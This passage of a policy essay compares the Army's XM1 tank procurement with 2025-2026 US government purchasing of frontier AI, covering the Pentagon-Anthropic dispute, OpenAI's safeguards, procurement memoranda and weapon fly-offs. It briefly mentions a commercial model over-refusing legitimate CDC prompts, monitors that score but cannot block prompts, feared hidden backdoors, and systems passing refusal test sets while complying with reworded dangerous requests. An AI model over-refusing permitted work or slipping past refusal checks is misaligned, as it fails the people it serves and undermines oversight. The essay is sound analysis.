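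Long driving tests were bound to find more faults in the engine than in the armour, because an engine has to run for thousands of miles in dirt, while armour mostly matters when a shell hits.

The commander's station is a better example of a problem that neither the Army nor Chrysler took on. Army testers in 1979 ranked it the tank's most critical fault after reliability. The Defense Systems Management College attributed the fault partly to too little early attention to how people would use the equipment. Chrysler had capable specialists in this area but did not always involve them, and the Army's programme office had assigned the subject to one engineer as an extra duty.

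### Fixed requirements

The companies could not trade away weight, width, reliability or durability. Of these, weight shaped the armour most. The task force had suggested 46 to 52 tons. In September 1972, after Army leaders argued about mobility, survivability and cost, the Chief of Staff set the weight at 58 tons.

This limit applied to the finished tank and formally left the design open, but in practice it ruled out the obvious way to protect a crew, adding steel. Chait and colleagues explain that early studies had shown steel alone could not give the protection the Army wanted at a reasonable weight. The programme therefore started with the intention of using the special armour, and companies had no realistic alternative.

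The Army set a minimum for protection but, unlike with the four fixed items, let bidders offer more. It wanted the most protection against both solid shot and shaped charges that an efficient combination of materials and design could give. The Defense Systems Management College printed required figures for ground clearance and the height of a step the tank had to climb, among other things, but none for armour, presumably because they were secret.

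Sources differ on how highly the Army ranked crew survivability. Chait and colleagues, following Kelly, put it first among 19 characteristics. The Defense Systems Management College's list, taken from the task force's report, ranks it third, behind firepower and mobility. Kelly's list splits firepower into several items, which may explain some of the difference, but not why crew survivability comes first.

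### Firing at the prototypes

In February 1976 each company handed over a hull and turret for ballistic vulnerability tests, in which the Army fires chosen munitions at chosen parts of a tank. Both companies' tanks went through the same test programme. A separate Army office, which had not designed the armour, evaluated these results and those of the other engineering tests. The Defense Systems Management College did not publish the results of individual shots.

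After Chrysler won, the Army used up one of the 11 pilot tanks in destructive tests at Aberdeen and sent another to White Sands to test its resistance to nuclear effects and electromagnetic radiation. Such tests are expensive because every shot can mean major repairs or a new target. The Ballistic Research Laboratory had therefore been building computer models of vehicle vulnerability since shortly after the Second World War. Until 1984, the models gave a single prediction for each shot and could not show how much the result might vary if the Army repeated the shot.

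The Army's scientists knew what was inside the armour, had methods for estimating what it would stop, and could compare their estimates with real hits. Knowing the design helped them choose and interpret firing tests, but they still needed to run those tests.

### Who could change the design

Chrysler gave the Army the complete technical data package, including the drawings, in November 1979, three years after it won the competition. But Chrysler kept the authority to change the design through the first two years of production, and the government took over that authority in the third.

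The Defense Systems Management College found that the contractor had made changes, in some cases repeatedly, without informing the government, and that these changes could invalidate test results. The Army might receive a different design from the one it had tested. The college did not say which parts had changed, so the armour may not have been affected.

The college blamed the Army as well as Chrysler. The contract had given the company authority over design changes because it was responsible for making the whole system work. The Army had not supervised closely enough, and its engineers were too busy with paperwork to do much engineering. The programme office did not set up a group to manage the tank's configuration until July 1979, when production was already under way. The college concluded that the government had to approve design changes during full development and early production,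 well before it took control of the XM1.

The Army also owned the tank plants in Lima and Detroit and the engine plant in Connecticut, which companies ran under contract. From the third production year, the Army bought engines, transmissions and final drives directly from their makers and supplied them to the prime contractor. General Dynamics bought Chrysler's tank business in March 1982, the same month the Detroit plant delivered its first M1s.

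The Army also kept its own armour specialists, who could keep improving the armour after the company making the tank changed. The Ballistic Research Laboratory later developed a version containing depleted uranium, a very dense metal, with money from the programme office, and worked with General Dynamics and the Energy Department to get it into the turret. The laboratory then designed new side armour, which General Dynamics was to build.

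### What the bidders kept to themselves

Competition made it harder for the Army to learn about the tanks it was paying for. The Defense Systems Management College reported that the companies, afraid of losing their competitive edge, were reluctant to release information beyond what the request for proposals or the contract required, even when programme staff needed it for planning. The Army also marked papers "Competition Sensitive" and let the companies attend only certain test-planning meetings, so that neither could pick up the other's ideas.

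This problem largely did not arise with the armour because the knowledge came from governments. The Army could give both companies the same information without exposing either one's trade secrets, and it did not need a bidder's cooperation to find out how the armour worked. Had Chrysler invented the armour, the Army would have had to know in advance what information to ask for and write its right to that information into the contract.

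### Could the Army have left safety to the sellers?

The XM1 offers little support for the claim that a buyer can leave safety design to the seller. The Army set a weight that steel armour could not meet, obtained an alternative from an ally, had its own laboratory adapt it, and gave both bidders access to it. The bidders still had the substantial job of building a good tank around that armour, and this work affected safety. General Motors' tank is usually said to have had better protection than Chrysler's, though both companies had been shown the same technology.

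The programme also does not show that leaving safety to the sellers would have failed, because nobody tried it. The Army's record should also worry anyone who wants the government to specify safety mechanisms. Its officers knew about the best tank armour in the world for seven years and did nothing with it. A detailed Army specification written in 1970 would probably have called for steel, and a company with a better idea would have had to persuade the Army to change it.

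By 1973 the Army had people who could recognise a good design, improve it and explain it to industry. Ratches and Lyons (2013), in *Critical Technology Events (CTEs) that Support the Rationale for Army Laboratories*, list this last task, translating users' needs into technology requirements for industry, among the ten functions of a military laboratory. Chait and colleagues put the armour group at only about 30 people, including the crews who ran the firing ranges. An agency that wanted to buy AI the way the Army bought the XM1 would need a similar group for AI safety mechanisms before it asked for bids.

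## How the Pentagon and civilian agencies buy frontier AI

The Army knew what it wanted the XM1 to withstand before any company had designed it. In July 2025, by contrast, the Pentagon gave frontier AI contracts to four companies that already had models on the market, and asked them to help it put those models to military use.

### What the Pentagon bought

The four companies were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and each contract was worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that they would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not say which missions the work would serve. Its chief AI officer, Doug Matty, spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions". *The Intercept* had to sue for the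 contract records that Biddle (2026) used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

The $200 million limit is close to the $196 million Chrysler bid in 1976 to develop the XM1, but consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since then. Chrysler also still had to turn a prototype into a finished tank, whereas the AI companies had already developed their models and the Pentagon was paying to adapt and apply them.

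Soon afterwards the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 it agreed with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mostly rent out computing power, so the Pentagon was buying several layers of the same technology rather than eight competing versions of one product.

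The companies agreed to supply their AI to the military "for lawful operational use". That phrase restricts how the military may use the product but doesn't specify what the product must do. It sets no requirements at any of the four levels at which a buyer can specify safety: results, the developer's process, the components around the model, and the inside of the model.

### What a military version contains

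The most detailed public account of one of these products is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes how the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's model. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon usually got it through another company's platform, so Anthropic was often a subcontractor.

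The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps only some of these protections. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy is looser and allows the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

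Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits and could not see what the military was asking the model to do.

The Pentagon had some control over the product. Anthropic hands over a finished model that does not change by itself, and the company cannot alter it or shut it down afterwards. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

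This is an acceptance test, and the Pentagon can repeat it for every version. The Army had less control over the early M1, when Chrysler sometimes changed parts without telling anyone. But the Pentagon can only accept or refuse a new model, not design the changes to it.

Safeguards designed for the public can also get in the way of official work. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. The agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so a filter suited to anonymous customers is presumably too strict for it.

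### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

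Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be terrible. That is a claim about the product, like an engine maker's statement of a maximum temperature. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. That is mostly a claim about what the law should be, which a supplier has no special standing to make.

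The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits on lawful military action. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had wanted a say in operations, and that its leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

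Michael's concern is reasonable even if the telephone call was only an offer to be flexible, because a commander should not have to find out during an operation whether a supplier approves. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

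Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

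Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based partly on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

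### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Under one of them, section 3252 of the military code, the Secretary can keep a company out of national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an adversary, that the government had punished it for its speech, and that it had been denied a fair process. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust.

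If the concession is right and Claude is no riskier than its competitors, the Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour applies to every frontier model it buys, and switching suppliers does not reduce that risk.

Anthropic lost in the second court. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority and the dissent. The law covers attempts to "manipulate" a system to "deny" its operation. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only skilful arrangement or control, with no bad motive needed, and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress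 had meant deceptive and subversive acts.

The rulings differ partly because the laws do, and partly because the appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference on national security.

Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a certain manipulator if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. That reading could cover more than usage policies. A seller-controlled filter that refuses a lawful request fits the description at least as well as a contract term does, because the filter actually stops the request. A bidder that takes the ruling seriously has a reason to leave such mechanisms out or let the Pentagon control them.

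On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force.

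By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and it said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). In September it expected to finish moving its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026), though Toh and Mullins doubted that it had found an adequate replacement. Other parts of the government were less wary. In April Amodei had talked with White House officials about working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

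### Who controls OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement allows all lawful uses. OpenAI said publicly that it kept full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other software it runs around its models, and that it would not supply models without safety training. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other equipment in the field, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

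On paper, OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic wrote two prohibitions into its contract but had no means of enforcing them. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording but says it runs the safeguards itself, which could let it block a request or change a filter without delivering a new model.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei described the "safety layer" that OpenAI had agreed on with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI, but the arrangement is hard to evaluate from outside. OpenAI's discretion protects people only if the company uses it, and a company that blocked lawful military requests would soon have the same argument Anthropic had.

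In terms of the four levels, the agreement extends to the components around the model. Unusually, the buyer accepts that the seller will choose the filters and may later change them. The Army similarly left Chrysler in control of changes to the early M1.

### The written rules

The White House budget office, which told agencies in 1976 to let companies compete with different designs, now writes the rules agencies follow on AI. It issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it.

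The memorandum on use covers "high-impact" AI, meaning uses with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide for human oversight. The agency can pass these duties to the seller only by writing them into the contract. The memorandum on buying directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. It also requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

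Neither memorandum applies to national security systems. A benefits office may therefore face stricter written requirements to test its AI than a military headquarters, although the Pentagon has its own rules and did test Claude.

Separate rules on political neutrality do bind the Pentagon. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order told the budget office to avoid over-prescription, to let vendors comply in different ways and, where practicable, to avoid requiring them to disclose model weights. This approach is close to the reasoning behind performance specifications.

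The budget office followed in December 2025 with a memorandum that requires agencies to obtain at least a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested it, user guidance, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including details of training and evaluations.

The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase. One helps the office that needs the AI choose how much transparency to require, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the last provides contract language. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but the guidance allows for the fact that a reseller will know less about a model than its developer does.

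The order's requirement that models be truthful concerns results, but the order sets no error rate. Its ban on encoding ideology also covers how developers train the model. Nobody can read a developer's intentions in the weights, so the buyer has to rely largely on documents. Oddly, the government wrote standard contract language for this before it had any comparable language for safety properties such as resistance to misuse. The same templates would work for safety with few changes, because an official chooses how much evidence the risk justifies and the bidder has to supply it.

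### The draft clause for civilian purchases

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from. In August 2025 it announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. It has also been drafting a standard AI clause. After industry objected to the first draft, GSA held a listening session and published a revised version as a proposed rule on 17 June 2026.

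The revised GSA AI clause drew more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were especially worried about models that the contractor did not make, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The clause has "flowdown" requirements, which a contractor must pass on to its suppliers. Nvidia argued that this makes no sense for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model may have no relationship with the government and never see government data, so it cannot agree to the requirements, and the clause would in effect exclude its model.

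Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said its members generally cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the model's provider from having people review content, or get the model's intermediate steps disclosed as fully as the clause requires.

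These companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed, and Palantir would like to sell a system without being responsible for its most unpredictable part. Their complaint is still partly right, because a contractor that only resells a model cannot change its training. But the contractor can choose the model, limit what it does and add checks around it. The XM1 contract made Chrysler responsible for the whole tank, including an engine that another company made, and somebody has to be responsible for a whole AI system in the same way.

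Nvidia also submitted a letter in which more than 230 companies argued that closed models are "not inherently safe" because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. An agency that holds open weights can at least run its own tests without the developer's permission and keep the same version indefinitely. But it has to do without the developer's filters unless it builds or buys replacements.

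The main terms, sorted by subject, look like this:

| Subject | What the rules and agreements provide | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Use rights | The Pentagon may use models for any lawful purpose | None: the term governs the buyer's conduct |
| Data | Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent; GSA's draft would also limit human review of content | The developer's process |
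| Neutrality | Models must be truthful and nonpartisan, and vendors must document compliance | Results and process, and the inside of the model through the ban on encoding ideology |
| Testing | Civilian agencies must test high-impact uses first; the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new Claude model | Results |
| Safety mechanisms | Civilian agencies must provide human oversight of high-impact uses; OpenAI chooses and runs its own safeguards | Components around the model |

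The government has therefore specified use rights much more firmly than safety mechanisms. A Senate bill would require large AI contractors to report security failures and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon, but that too would be a process requirement.

### A product with other customers

These purchases are a poor match for the XM1. The Army paid for the tank's development and was at first its only intended customer, apart from possible sales to allies. It could impose a cost ceiling and a weight limit on Chrysler and General Motors because they had no other market for the tank. AI companies develop their models largely with private money and sell them to businesses and the public. If the Pentagon demands a change that other customers would dislike, the company has to make a separate version or turn down the work.

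Companies do make separate versions for government, such as Claude Gov, and Vincent's September report describes "military-tuned" frontier models in early use across the department. But the government is still mostly adjusting someone else's design. It gets involved after the developer has chosen the training data and taught the model what to refuse. At the equivalent stage of the XM1 competition, the Army would have been comparing sketches.

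Army planners also knew which enemy they expected the XM1 to fight, so they could list the shells it had to stop. A general-purpose model may both summarise supply reports and help to choose targets. Toh and Mullins describe language models as one of the tools in the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses in many targeting operations. When a contract covers "agentic workflows" for unnamed missions, the seller has no particular danger to design against.

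The Pentagon bought frontier AI from four companies in 2025 and made agreements with eight in 2026, rather than picking one winner. Most of these companies will keep competing whatever it decides. This puts the Pentagon in a better position than the Army was in after November 1976, when it had only one tank company. An agency can compare new models every few months, and a supplier that performs badly can lose work quickly. The comparison is useful only if the agency tests for safety as well as capability.

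Toh and Mullins, who want the military to rebuild its own expertise, write that the United States increasingly outsourced technology development from the end of the 1970s and lost much of its ability to maintain systems and manage purchases. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited capacity to oversee it. "Rents" is a little too strong for Claude Gov, since Anthropic could not switch it off. But the Army of 1973 owned tank plants, employed armour scientists and eventually received the tank's drawings, while the Pentagon has no comparable claim to the internals of a frontier model.

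A closer match to the XM1 would be a system that the government pays a company to build around an AI model for a known purpose, such as the Maven platform or a control-room assistant for a power grid. The buyer of such a system can describe the job, require particular checks and hold a competition between designs. It can also ask to own the result. The Pentagon did not manage this with Maven, which taxpayers paid to develop but which Palantir owns and licenses to the military.

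## The case for letting AI developers compete on their own designs

An electricity company that wants an AI assistant for its control room could leave nearly all the engineering to the bidders. It would state the results it needs and what the system must never do, let several developers design their own systems, test them and buy the best. Supporters of this approach would leave the safety mechanisms to the developers too. Two Pentagon reformers, David Packard in 1971 and William Perry in 1994, made most of the arguments for this approach when discussing how to buy weapons. Officials and companies repeated some of those arguments about AI in 2025 and 2026.

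### Why the seller should do the designing

An AI developer knows what went into its model, which safety methods it tried and which of them failed. A government office drawing up a design would have to guess at much of this. Perry, then Secretary of Defense, thought the Pentagon had similarly fallen behind industry in electronics. He said detailed military specifications had left weapons with older technology than new products on the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*. In July 2025, the Pentagon's chief AI officer likewise spoke of using commercially available solutions. OpenAI went further in 2026, saying it kept full discretion over its own safeguards.

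The buyer knows more than the developer about some things. The electricity company knows which power line feeds the hospital, and in the XM1 competition the Army's scientists knew more about armour than either bidder.

Supporters also argue that a design specified in a contract is out of date by the time the product arrives. McNally (1998), in *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?*, repeated Perry's figures of three to four years for a commercial design cycle and eight to ten for a military one. Frontier models change faster still. A contract that names a particular filter could oblige the developer to install one that attackers have already learned to beat. This is a good reason not to name filters, but a weaker reason to avoid lasting rules, such as requiring an operator to approve each action. In the simulated Greek power grid described earlier, the software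 that enforced that rule worked with four different language models.

Competing designs can also show a buyer what is possible. *The Laird-Packard Way* (Fredrickson, 2020) recounts that in September 1971 Packard, a co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, asked Congress to fund prototypes that companies would build to meet "performance goals, not detailed specifications". Packard wanted to cut the government's requests for proposals from about 250 pages to 25 and let the companies change their designs as they went. The Pentagon could then judge a weapon by how it performed rather than by a company's proposal.

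There is decent evidence for letting developers compete on their own designs. *Competition as an Acquisition Strategy* (Bell, 1983) studied four weapons that the Pentagon had bought after a contest between prototypes. In three of the four cases, the government at first doubted major cost-saving ideas and accepted them only after seeing them work. If it had written the design in advance, it would probably have left those ideas out. An AI buyer could similarly test several companies' systems on the same set of dangerous requests and use the best refusal rate as a realistic requirement in the contract.

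A contractor that chose the design cannot blame the government's drawings when the product fails, as one that built to those drawings could. The Army took advantage of this when it bought the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun designed by a Ford subsidiary. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the contract required Ford to correct design faults at no extra charge, whereas the usual warranty covered only bad workmanship.

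Holding a company to such a promise is harder. In 1969 Grumman agreed to ceiling prices for the Navy's F-14 fighter, and in 1971 Packard made it build a batch at a loss. Fredrickson writes that Grumman waited until Packard had left and renegotiated in 1974, raising the price of each aircraft from $9.7 million to $17.9 million. The Navy had no ready alternative. Some AI companies do not want to make the promise at all. Palantir, for example, objected to answering for other companies' models.

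The premise most specific to AI is that nobody can yet write a specification that makes a model safe. Researchers often cannot trace how a model reaches its output, so any government design for its internal workings would be a guess and might stop a developer from using something better. President Trump's 2025 order on political neutrality similarly warned against over-prescription.

If nobody knows how to specify a safe model, the developers don't know either, and competition between them will not by itself produce one. A buyer can still write exact specifications for the parts around the model.

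### Perry's order

Perry set out his policy in *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a Department of Defense memorandum he signed that June. Pentagon buyers had to use performance specifications for new systems and major upgrades. If that was impractical, they had to use an industry standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, and they needed a waiver to do so. The government would control changes to what a product had to do, and contractors would be responsible for the detailed design. The department extended the policy to management and manufacturing requirements in existing contracts in a follow-up memorandum.

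Perry made an exception for the nuclear reactors that drive warships, letting the director of naval nuclear propulsion keep deciding which specifications to use. He justified this only by citing a law, but the exception makes sense for a product that could fail disastrously and whose buyer has an office able to specify it. Someone who believes frontier AI could also fail disastrously might want the same exception, but the buyer would first need such an office.

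Perry also told the services to reduce direct oversight by replacing some testing and inspection with process controls and industry standards. A buyer can use performance specifications without reducing oversight. A buyer that gives up control of the design arguably needs more testing, because it has fewer other ways to find out what it is getting.

McNally, an Air Force contracting officer, supported Perry's aim but called the services' implementation "overzealous". He wrote that they were banning military specifications without checking whether a commercial one existed. Some of the roughly 30,000 military specifications and standards guarded against mistakes that armies had already made. In 1942 a German armoured division on its way to Stalingrad could move only 42 of its 104 tanks, because mice had eaten the wiring insulation in the rest. Military specifications later called for rodent-proof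 insulation. AI buyers have fewer such lessons to discard, though they will presumably learn more over time.

The Pentagon did change its paperwork. In June 1999 its *Performance Requirements Study* reported that the department had rejected its old "how-to" requirements, but it is harder to say whether this produced better weapons.

### Two fly-offs

The A-X was the Air Force's programme for an aircraft to support troops on the ground. In May 1970, the Air Force requested a durable aircraft that was easy to maintain in the field and able to carry a powerful 30 mm gun, with a cockpit armoured against small-arms fire. It chose the gun through a separate competition. Bidders could make the aircraft heavier or less capable to meet the cost target. Six companies responded, and the Air Force paid Northrop and Fairchild to build prototypes.

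The two designs competed in 284 hours of test flights in 1972. Fairchild won in January 1973, with high marks for ease of maintenance, and its aircraft became the A-10. The Air Force then bought ten more aircraft for testing and did not start full production until 1975. Fredrickson mentions no serious technical failure, though Senator Weicker, in whose state the losing aircraft's engine was made, suspected political favouritism.

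The A-X competition is a good example of companies competing on their own designs, but the Air Force did not leave safety entirely to them. It specified a safety mechanism, the armoured cockpit, and let the bidders work out how to build it.

The Air Force started the Lightweight Fighter competition in January 1972 with even fewer demands. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition*, the Air Force asked for a highly manoeuvrable fighter with low weight and cost, set a price goal of $3 million and gave the companies considerable latitude. It did not commit to producing either design. The programme explored technologies such as "fly-by-wire", in which the pilot's controls send signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. Pilots were wary of fly-by-wire until they saw how well the YF-16 flew.

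Every pilot who flew both prototypes preferred the YF-16 to the YF-17, and the Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975. The Navy later adopted a version of the YF-17 as the F/A-18, and manufacturers have built more than 6,000 of the two types combined. The competition gave the government two good aircraft, and the government could not have known beforehand that either would work.

The flights did not test everything a finished fighter has to do, because the prototypes lacked the electronics and weapons needed for combat. Packard had warned Congress that such a prototype would need much more engineering before production. The YF-16's builders also saved money on tests by designing in extra margins of safety, according to *Influence of Prototype Concept and Cost Ceilings on Airframe Design and Manufacture*. AI developers cannot save on tests this way, because they have no way to add a margin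 to a model's weights comparable to making a wing stronger than the calculations require.

### The Sergeant York

In 1977 the Army began a programme for a gun to protect forward troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. It gave the two competing companies, Ford and General Dynamics, 12 firm requirements and a ranked list of 43 more that they could trade away to lower the price. Ford gave up night vision. The Army insisted on an existing tank chassis and proven components, but otherwise gave the companies what GAO called "free rein". Army officials mostly just read the companies' reports and held a two-day review at each company every three months.

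The Army tested both prototypes in a shoot-off in 1980. Both had many faults, partly because their components had come from other weapons and did not work well together. GAO had advised the Army that January to develop both designs further before choosing. The Army chose Ford in May 1981 anyway and postponed durability and cold-weather tests until after production began.

Ford's contract contained fixed-price options for the first three years of production, which depended on the date regardless of how well the gun worked. The Army used two of them to order 146 guns before it had tested one in conditions resembling battle.

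In contract tests that ended in May 1985, the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including one in detecting targets. After realistic trials ended the next month, the Army thought the gun did much better than the weapon it was meant to replace, but the Pentagon's independent testing office found it only slightly better than other available weapons, ineffective at air defence and too often out of service. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled the programme that August, after Ford had delivered 64 of the 614 guns the Army had planned to buy.

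Ford replied that the gun had met the Army's contract specifications, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. That claim was only slightly overstated. Weinberger suggested that the gun had never had the range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles. If he was right, a gun could largely meet the Army's requirements and still be unable to do its job. The warranty did not help, because it covered the contract's specifications under controlled conditions, not performance in battle.

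A buyer of AI could make the same mistake by requiring a certain refusal rate. A system might refuse 99% of the dangerous requests in the contract's test set and still comply when people word such requests differently.

The A-X bidders and Ford had similar freedom over design, so design freedom cannot explain why the A-10 succeeded and the Sergeant York failed. A clearer difference is that the Air Force allowed two more years of development between choosing the A-10 and starting full production, while the Army tied its orders for the Sergeant York to fixed dates.

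### A contractor responsible for everything

In the 1990s the Pentagon went further and gave some contractors "total system performance responsibility". GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) describes this as a contract condition that makes the main contractor responsible for integrating all the parts of a weapon and meeting its performance requirements. In theory, the government gets a finished system and can hold one company responsible if it fails.

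The best-known case is SBIRS High, a set of satellites and sensors for detecting missile launches, which the Pentagon began in 1996 with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. The government set 18 key performance requirements. The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), by a panel of outside experts, said that having more than four or five leaves a programme manager too little room for trade-offs. The government had not ranked its lower-level requirements or defined them well, so Lockheed Martin had to interpret them as it went along.

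The SBIRS programme tried to save money by cutting back on detailed design analysis and component tests. In August 2001 it passed its main design review with half of its drawings finished, although GAO considered 90% good practice. Engineers later found that interference from the first sensor exceeded the limits for its host satellite at 148 frequencies. Their 39 changes to the sensor removed most of the interference but delayed delivery. In 2009 GAO put the programme's estimated cost at $12.2 billion, up from $4.4 billion at the start, for one satellite fewer.

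The Pentagon took total responsibility for SBIRS High away from Lockheed Martin when it restructured the space programme's contract in 2002. The Defense Science Board concluded that giving the contractor that responsibility had sidelined the government's own managers, and called SBIRS High a case study in how not to run a space programme. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) reported that the Pentagon was returning to stronger oversight of space programmes in general. By 2011, GAO was reporting that SBIRS High was making progress and would probably bring significant advances.

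Lockheed Martin's freedom was only part of the problem. The government changed the requirements 94 times before the restructuring and delayed some launches by two years to pay for other things. The company's bid was also unrealistically low. The Defense Science Board blamed a general habit of bidding whatever price would win, which is a fault of competition more than of performance specifications.

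SBIRS shows the danger of letting the seller decide what the buyer needs. The Pentagon risks repeating that mistake when it asks AI companies for "agentic workflows" without naming the missions. Supporters of competing designs can oppose such requests without contradicting themselves, since Packard also wanted the government to set the goals and judge the results.

### What competition did to costs

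Bell worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. He compared 14 weapon programmes that had held prototype competitions with 27 that had not. After inflation, the cost of each weapon typically grew by 3.1% a year in the programmes with competitions and 5.8% in those without. The programmes varied so much that Bell could be only 77% confident that competition was associated with lower growth.

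He also studied four competitions in detail:

| Programme | Yearly growth in unit cost | Estimated saving per dollar spent on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Apache helicopter | 9.9% | None |
| M1 tank | 4.3% | $2.40 |
| Sergeant York gun | -0.3% | $9.90 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | 2.3% | $1.20 |

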